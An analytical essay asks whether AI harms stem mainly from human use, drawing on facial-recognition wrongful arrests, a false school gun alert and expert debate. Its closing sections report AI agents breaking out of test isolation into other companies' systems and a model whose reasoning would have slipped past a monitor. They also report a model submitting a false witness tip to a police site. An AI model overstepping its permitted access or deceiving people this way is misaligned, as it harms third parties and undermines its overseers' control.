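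Fortune (2023) reported that police stopped Reid on an interstate the day after Thanksgiving, as he was driving to his mother's home. An officer had checked his number plate and found both warrants. Five days later, Reid's lawyer gave the sheriff's office photographs and video of him. The thief was 30 to 40 pounds heavier than Reid and did not have the mole on Reid's face. A judge withdrew the Jefferson Parish warrant the same day. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the sheriff's office later agreed to pay Reid $200,000.

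Malik (2023) argued in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* that Reid's jailing had less to do with artificial intelligence than with human decisions. People built and trained the software, and others deployed it. A detective accepted the match and described it as a credible source, and officers ignored Reid's protests. Malik describes blaming the machine for these decisions as "moral outsourcing", a phrase taken from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury.

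Malik wrote days after leading figures in the AI industry signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. He thought such "fantasy fears" distracted people from harms like Reid's and from a surveillance system that nobody can opt out of.

His list of decisions begins with those made by the people who created and trained the software, and a badly trained model is also the result of human decisions. The list therefore supports the claim that humans are responsible for what AI does, but not the narrower claim that the harm arises in use.

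### Safety as a property of the setting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the narrower claim in March 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email can be ordinary because the danger is in the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse must sit outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

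The essay supports the thesis less than its title suggests. It is mainly about misuse and expressly leaves out over-reliance on flawed models, a kind of harm it says makes sense to investigate by studying models. The essay is referring to legal and medical advice, but a detective who over-trusts a face match makes the same kind of mistake.

Part of their reasoning applies to face searches. The software receives only photographs, so it cannot determine whether the suspect was at work on the day of the crime, or whether the probe image came from a security camera or from somebody's stolen Facebook picture. Better training would not change this, because the information is not in the face. Somebody with access to the rest of the case has to look for it.

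Engineers have long assessed the safety of machines in the place where people will use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and trace it to the space and military projects of around 1950. They point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in different settings. In a care home it must limit its force when it touches frail people, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

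McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" safety to mean the tests that AI companies run on a general model before anyone has settled on a use for it, such as tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. They want to combine this work with the safety analysis of each use, so that what developers learn about a model's limits informs that analysis.

They also explain why a component is hard to assess on its own. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone or in other combinations. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual car. NIST's tests of face recognition algorithms have a similar limit, because a good result on mugshots does not show what will happen when a detective in Jefferson Parish uses the algorithm on a frame of shop video.

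In many industries, a company must write a safety case before putting a system into service. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose in a particular place. A safety case for Jefferson Parish would have had to show what would stop a false match from leading to an arrest. According to Reid's complaint, the sheriff's office had no standard for image quality and did not ensure that a second person reviewed a match. The judge could not act as a safeguard either, because he did not know about the search. That left the detective as what engineers call a single point of failure, because once the software had returned a false match, the detective's error alone was enough to cause a wrongful arrest.

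In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger call safety "a human and social concern, not a technical one". They were criticising the British government's 2023 plan to rely on technical experts to make AI safe. One of their examples is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood. During the pandemic, these devices often failed to detect dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin.

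The example supports their case for involving people who understand patients, but it counts against focusing on use. A nurse could follow the instructions perfectly and still get a wrong reading because the fault was in the device. A better-calibrated device would have corrected the fault for every nurse.

### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but their points can be combined into a strong version of it:

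1. Every wrongful arrest needed a person to act on a match without corroboration.
2. No software will be free of false matches when police search millions of photographs.
3. Most of the preventable harm therefore lies in how people use the software.
4. The same is true of AI in general.

The opening claim is partly true by definition, since software cannot arrest anybody. The substantive part is the phrase "without corroboration". That phrase fits Osorio's case, and Reid's as he tells it. It fits the arrests of Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson only if a witness's choice from a lineup does not count as corroboration. There are good reasons to give such a choice little weight when the lineup follows a face search, but many police officers and prosecutors would disagree.

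A false match was as necessary to these arrests as the failure to check it. If the software had not returned Reid, Bartholomew would have had no reason to consider a man in Georgia. The arrest of "Nick" in Jacksonville is an exception, because the software was right about the photograph and the police were wrong about who had sent it.

Facial recognition software will always make some errors, at least while it cannot tell identical twins apart, and so will detectives. That is no more a reason to stop working on the software than to stop training the police. The relevant comparison is how much each can improve and how much money and effort that would take.

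### What "main" could mean

The number of wrongful arrests can be written as a product:

wrongful arrests = searches × share that send detectives a wrong person × share of those people whom police arrest

Suppose, using invented figures, that police make 10,000 searches, that 2 per cent of them lead a detective to pursue the wrong person, and that police arrest 5 per cent of those people. That makes ten wrongful arrests. Now suppose that new software would halve the number of people wrongly pursued, and that a rule requiring detectives to check alibis would cut the share arrested to 0.5 per cent.

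| Change | Wrong people sent to detectives | Share arrested | Wrongful arrests | Arrests prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 5% | 10 | – |
| Better software | 100 | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Alibi rule | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 9 |
| Both | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |

The software alone would prevent five arrests and the rule alone would prevent nine, a total of 14, but there were only ten to prevent. Either perfect software or perfect detectives would prevent all ten. It therefore makes no sense to divide the harm between the model and its use, as the third step of the argument seems to do.

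A more useful measure is how much harm a change prevents for a given amount of effort. If the software and the rule in the table take the same effort, the rule is the better choice. Once the rule is in place, the new software prevents only another half an arrest, much less than it would prevent without the rule. But the software can be the better choice if it takes less effort. British police were using an old version of their search software, and upgrading it may take much less effort than changing the habits of thousands of officers.

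By this measure, the American arrests do suggest that the problem is human use, because police so often failed to check an alibi. Reid's case shows how little effort a check can take. The sheriff's office dropped its warrant the day it saw a few photographs and a video, which it could have asked for in July.

But officers may not check a match even when told to. After Reid's release, a deputy chief wrote to the sheriff that staff had been told, when they first got facial recognition, to find supporting evidence before seeking a warrant. If that is right, Jefferson Parish had already tried the easiest remedy, and it failed. Any estimate of the effort required has to include supervisors who read warrant applications and refuse the weak ones.

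In London, by contrast, the fall in mistaken stops seems to have come mainly from the software and its settings. So whether improving the software or how people use it would add more safety for the same effort depends on the kind of search and on what the police have already fixed.

The number of wrongful arrests also depends on how many searches police run, not just on the software and how detectives use it. Detroit police now make far fewer searches, which means fewer wrongful arrests even if the software and the detectives stay the same. But police also lose the leads those searches would have produced.

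### O'Keefe's reply

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepts that many safeguards belong in the wider system or in the setting where people use it, but argues that others work best in the model. In his view, deciding where a safeguard belongs takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that rule out either option do not help.

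The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is useful, and they list exceptions to their own rule. For example, a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children because that material is wrong whatever anyone does with it.

They originally listed non-consensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected. A model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented, so it can refuse the abusive requests only by refusing all requests for sexual images of adults. They still think a blanket refusal is worthwhile here, because society loses much less if a model refuses to make nude pictures than if it refuses to write emails. This comes close to conceding O'Keefe's point. A model that lacks context can still be the best place for a safeguard if its mistaken refusals do little harm.

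Vendors could build safeguards of this kind into face search software, for example by making it reject a probe image in which a cap and shadow hide most of the face. Police would lose some leads, but the safeguard would protect people wherever an agency used the product, even if that agency had no policy and no training. But no vendor could build in a check on Reid's whereabouts, so police have to make that check themselves.

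O'Keefe's approach also avoids sorting everything into "model" or "use". The threshold and the percentage sign after a similarity score can both contribute to a wrongful arrest, but they are not part of the neural network, and the detective did not choose them.

Reviewers catch some algorithms' false matches more easily than others', so a police force that changes its software also changes how well its staff perform. Both percentages in the table above would then change, so a fair comparison would have to test software and staff together.

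### A correct match for a bad purpose

Even if facial recognition software never made a mistake, a government could use it to identify everyone at a peaceful protest and then dismiss them from their jobs. Because every match would be right, checking the matches would not protect the protesters and would only make officials more certain about whom to punish.

Safety engineers distinguish a system that fails from one that does harm while working as designed. McDermid and colleagues report that the growth of autonomous machines has led engineers to study the second problem, which they call the "safety of the intended function", more explicitly. A small example comes from the Peppermill casino in Reno, where software wrongly matched Jason Killinger to a man whose original offence was falling asleep. Even if the match had been correct, guards would have handcuffed a man over that offence.

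Vallor and Luger ask whether people would be willing to trade justice or civil liberty for safety, and quote Rousseau's remark that people can also live tranquilly in dungeons. A perfectly accurate search might well help police catch more criminals, and would make some people feel safer. But testing its accuracy cannot establish whether police should be able to search for anyone, for any reason.

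The protester's case is the best support for the view that use matters most, and it fits Malik's wider worry about surveillance. But it concerns a different problem from over-trust and needs a different remedy. Better software reduces wrongful arrests, but it also makes an unjust search more effective. Corroborating a match protects a man like Reid but doesn't help the protester, who needs a law that limits whom the authorities may look for and a court willing to enforce it.

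### The school alert in Baltimore County

The last step of the argument extends the claim that human use is the main safety problem from face searches to all AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use fits the claim well, since it requires somebody with bad intentions. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, fit less well because they can arise even if each user behaves sensibly. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, which a user may be able to check, and loss of control, where there may be no user able to check anything.

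On 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland who had been eating a bag of crisps. Omnilert's software, which searches the school district's camera images for guns, had flagged him by mistake. At first, the case looks like strong evidence that human use, not the model, is the main safety problem.

News reports said the software took the crisp packet for a gun, and a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag. The state's inspector general for education concluded instead that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, The Baltimore Banner reported. On either account the alert was false, and the people whose job was to check it recognised this almost at once. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

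| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | The software sends an alert |
| 7.05 to 7.06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police department employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal opened the alert on a phone, watched the video and enlarged the image, but did not notice the message cancelling the alert until after police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss that message. The alert went to 15 people, although the district says it sent most staff such alerts only for their information.

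Human review worked, but armed officers still came. Over-trust alone does not explain this. The principal looked at the picture and tried to contact safety staff, though the district's procedure was to work with them before anyone called the police. The biggest weakness was that the system sent an alarming picture to people who had no decision to make, then relied on a separate text message to cancel the alert. The inspector general recommended that staff use the company's app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the district reconsider how many people receive them.

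The software's error rate still mattered. Of the thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 per cent had required a call to the police. Even good software could have a rate this low, because guns in schools are rare and most alarms about rare events are false. But every false alarm is another chance for someone to miss a cancellation. If staff mistakenly passed on one in 1,000 cancelled alerts, 5,000 cancelled alerts would send police to a school about five times. Software that raised half as many false alarms would halve that number.

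Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". That describes the evening better than blaming the software or the principal alone.

### AI agents that acted without a user

In the school and in Jefferson Parish, the harm came after a person acted on the software's output. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, can cause harm without a person taking that step. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

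Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Nobody read an output from Claude and decided to act on it. However, people had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models had internet access even though they had been told they did not. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

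In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, which put the fault mainly in the setting. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models were also at fault because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing the task and had been reckless about the harm this could do.

Anthropic then compared several models in a simulation of one incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most worrying of the real incidents, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The company is cautious about how far a simulation predicts behaviour in the real world, but the gap is large, and because the setting was the same, it came from the models rather than from how people used them.

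These incidents also weaken the reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor applied to phishing. The model in their example could not make a safe decision because it never saw the harmful web page. But an agent that works for hours gathers its own context, and Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The failure was in how the model used that evidence.

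As with face matches, the model also affected how easily a check would catch its errors. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems reads a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

Malik could rightly reply that people trained these models, set up the tests and left the connection open. The companies remain responsible for what happened. But if "human decisions" include training a model, the phrase no longer separates use from the model, and it gives no reason to study users instead of models. Malik also based his dismissal of "fantasy fears" on the AI of 2023, which he described as good at cutting and pasting text. That description is out of date now that agents have broken into real companies' systems.

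The claim that human use is the main problem therefore does not hold for AI in general. It is most convincing where a person must decide whether to act on an output, has time to check it, and can find evidence that the software does not have. A detective with a face match usually meets all three conditions. When an AI agent acts directly on other computers, there may be nobody in that position, so the agent's own behaviour and the barriers around it matter much more. Anthropic wants its models to behave well even when other safeguards fail, but those safeguards must also work when a model behaves badly.

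A smaller incident involved both kinds of safeguard. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in a form saying it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area at the time. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

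*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Officials did not explain why the site treated it as spam, so the filter may be reliable or may have caught this tip by chance. If the tip had got through, a detective would have received what looked like a witness's account. In a case that already had a face match, the detective could even have taken the invented sighting as corroboration, unless they tried to speak to the witness.
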